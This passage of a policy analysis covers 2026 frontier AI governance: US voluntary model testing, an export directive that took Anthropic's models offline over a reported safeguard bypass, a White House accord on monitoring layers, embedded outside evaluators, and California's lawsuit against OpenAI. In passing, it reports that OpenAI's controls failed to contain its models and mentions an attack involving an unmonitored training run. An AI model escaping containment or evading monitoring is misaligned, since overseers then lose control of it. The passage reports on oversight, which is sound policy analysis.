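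These rules probably explain part of the three companies' results in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute writes that each company's rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than its own leadership on safety. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- for current harms, better than Meta's D-, though DeepSeek also got a D- under the same rules. None of the three has published a safety framework, and Chinese law doesn't require one. The institute says it would be "complete passivity" for them to leave the dangers of highly advanced AI entirely to the government.

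### Washington's voluntary tests

The US federal government began 2026 with few powers designed for frontier AI, then found other powers it could use. Under President Biden, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let government scientists test major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar tests in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests the models for cybersecurity and national security risks but can't block a release. xAI has a tiny safety team, so free testing by government specialists could meaningfully improve its ability to make its models safe, if the company acts on the results.

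On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a secret benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval.

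The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to join, the criteria covered too few models, or reviewers had too little time. The benchmark also concerns only cyberattacks, so a model could pass it and still be dangerous in biology.

### The order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could remove a model from the market. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply in time, the company had to switch both models off for everyone.

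In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models. But it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

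Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company promised to give federal authorities its future models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. If the two models brought in 10% of Anthropic's average daily revenue for the first half of the year, the interruption cost about $160 million, or 160 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53.

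A penalty of that size can change a developer's behaviour, but Anthropic had little way of knowing how to avoid it. The company had the best grade in the safety index and was in a dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the dispute may have been the real reason. The government cited national security, and Mythos 5 did have unusual hacking skills. If companies believe that safeguards reduce the risk of a ban from 10% to 2%, a possible loss of $160 million gives them reason to spend up to about $13 million on safeguards. If they believe the risk is 10% with or without safeguards, they are better off spending the money on good relations with the government.

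### Is it a licence?

OpenAI's next release suggested that Anthropic was not an isolated case. OpenAI had planned to give everyone access to GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

In early August, the administration showed leading developers the framework that the June order required. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but a source said the government had not clearly defined either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment where even the company's staff have limited access. This is stricter than anything in SB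 53 because it could stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally before anyone outside has examined it.

The government has not published the framework and, according to The Information, was still refusing to release information about it in early November. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. He writes that these steps together work like a licence, though none is one on its own. Companies that saw what happened to Anthropic can hardly treat the next request as optional. Conner (2026) added in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, that nobody outside knows which models the framework covers or whether it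 bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would harm safety if it applied to the UK AI Security Institute, which has found problems that developers had missed.

Like Conner, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from late June, called the order an involuntary licensing system in practice, and it pointed to the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Just Security, a legal forum, argued that a compulsory system would need a law behind it and that courts would quickly block one that lacked it. But a court can rule only if someone sues, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer a delay of a few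 weeks to a lawsuit. "Licensing" therefore describes developers' behavior more accurately than their legal duties.

A shared waiting period has some merit as a remedy for competitive pressure, because a delay hurts a developer much less if its rivals have to wait too. The developer can also run its own tests during the review. But the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, so Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would not have to wait. Federal lawmakers may find it hard to cover these models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave only a narrow path to federal rules for them.

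### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI develop frontier models, and Nvidia is best known for the chips they run on. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

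- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

A company that does none of this faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safety earns the trust that innovation needs. Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

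The best argument for the accord is that companies can adopt these layers now, without waiting for Congress, and that outside audits would be a large change for some signatories. xAI would have to add the most. But Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and OpenAI's controls failed to contain its models in July. The companies that were already doing the most therefore have less to change, and the accord gives nobody a way to compel the others.

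Gan objects that the accord doesn't address speed. In the race model described earlier, audits can lower the risk by improving safety work, but each developer still gains as much from arriving first, so it would offset part of the improvement by going faster. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each company would still set its own pace.

Gan acknowledges that the model can't measure how well audits work. An auditor who finds an unmonitored training run could prevent an attack like the one in July even if nobody slows down. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. A developer that would be careful if its rivals were can't tell from a confidential report whether they are. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly about standards and could share results there, though Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

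### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

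In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a similar arrangement with METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Unlike bank examiners, who work for a government that can restrict or close the bank, METR can only report what it finds, and a company that dislikes the reports can end the arrangement. The redactions could also matter a great deal, since Anthropic earlier withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how fast AI was speeding up its research. Even so, people with daily access are more likely than an annual reviewer to notice that a team has skipped a test or left some agents unmonitored.

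METR now works inside two close rivals. With their permission, it could tell each whether the other keeps its promises, which a developer needs to know if it will invest in safety only when its rivals do. But these two companies lead the safety index, and no trailing developer has announced a comparable arrangement, so the evaluators may help reduce the shortfall while the gap grows.

### Did deadlines produce safety frameworks?

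The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their safety frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The other four companies in the institute's index had no framework. The companies with frameworks are almost exactly those subject to SB 53's main duties, which suggests that the law had some effect.

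SB 53 can't explain why the first versions of these frameworks exist, though, because Meta and xAI both published theirs in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed it. That was just as the deadline arrived for 16 companies that had promised in Seoul to publish one. The promise carried no penalty, and two other trailing developers that made it, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), have not kept it. SB 53 probably did more to make the American companies expand and maintain their frameworks than to make them write them in the first place.

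Improving their documents also didn't guarantee that companies would behave better. Meta and xAI faced the same laws, but Meta's overall score rose as the deadlines approached while xAI's fell.

### Why Mistral comes last under the strictest law

Mistral's position is weak evidence that European regulation failed, because the institute stopped collecting material on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

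The Act's requirements also differ from the index's criteria. A signatory of the Code sends its framework to the AI Office and has to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce risks. Mistral could therefore have a framework that the public can't see. The company may also have fewer duties than the leaders, because the heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

These excuses don't cover everything. European law did not prevent Mistral from publishing the framework it had promised in Seoul, and a first version costs little. The institute also found that Mistral's current model did poorly on safety tests and that the company's leaders sometimes dismissed the most serious risks. Mistral looks more like a firm that disagrees about the risks than one that lacks competence. If it still hasn't published a framework after the AI Office has used its new powers for a year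 or two, the case against the law will be much stronger.

### Has anyone paid a penalty?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have been fined under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Both laws are new, so the lack of known fines doesn't show that every developer has complied or that regulators have given up on enforcement.

California has turned to the courts instead. In August its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, the day the company signed the White House accord, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public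 by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

The suit relies on public nuisance and consumer protection law, which states used against other industries long before AI statutes existed, so it doesn't depend on whether the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident. If Bonta wins, OpenAI could have to pay for harm that SB 53 didn't require it to report, and other developers would have a stronger reason to monitor their tests. But a lawsuit can take years, and Bonta has not yet proved his accusations.

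The government imposed the heaviest penalty so far, the June export order, on the company with the best safety grade, and it did so without a published standard. Trailing developers could easily conclude that being less capable protects them better than taking more care would.

### What the new Congress may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Lawmakers can hold hearings without the president's consent, so the most likely early result is more public information about the August framework and the decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

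New federal laws would be hard to pass without Trump's support. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong legislation had become much more likely but would still need his signature. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

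Several bills already exist. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would make a civilian agency responsible for overseeing frontier models. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that such an agency "can be seen and questioned", unlike the security services. Conner also mentions an AI Kill Switch Act. He wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, as long as the government discloses its reasons and the company can go to court. Anthropic asked for something similar in June. Such a law would keep the only sanction that has really hurt a developer and specify what companies must do to avoid it.

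The state laws could be given up in exchange for federal rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered several agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). The law firm Pillsbury reported in June on a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws. If the federal rules were stricter than SB 53, developers in every state would have to meet a higher standard. If they only repeated the accord's four layers without a penalty, developers would be freed from the few enforceable duties they now have.
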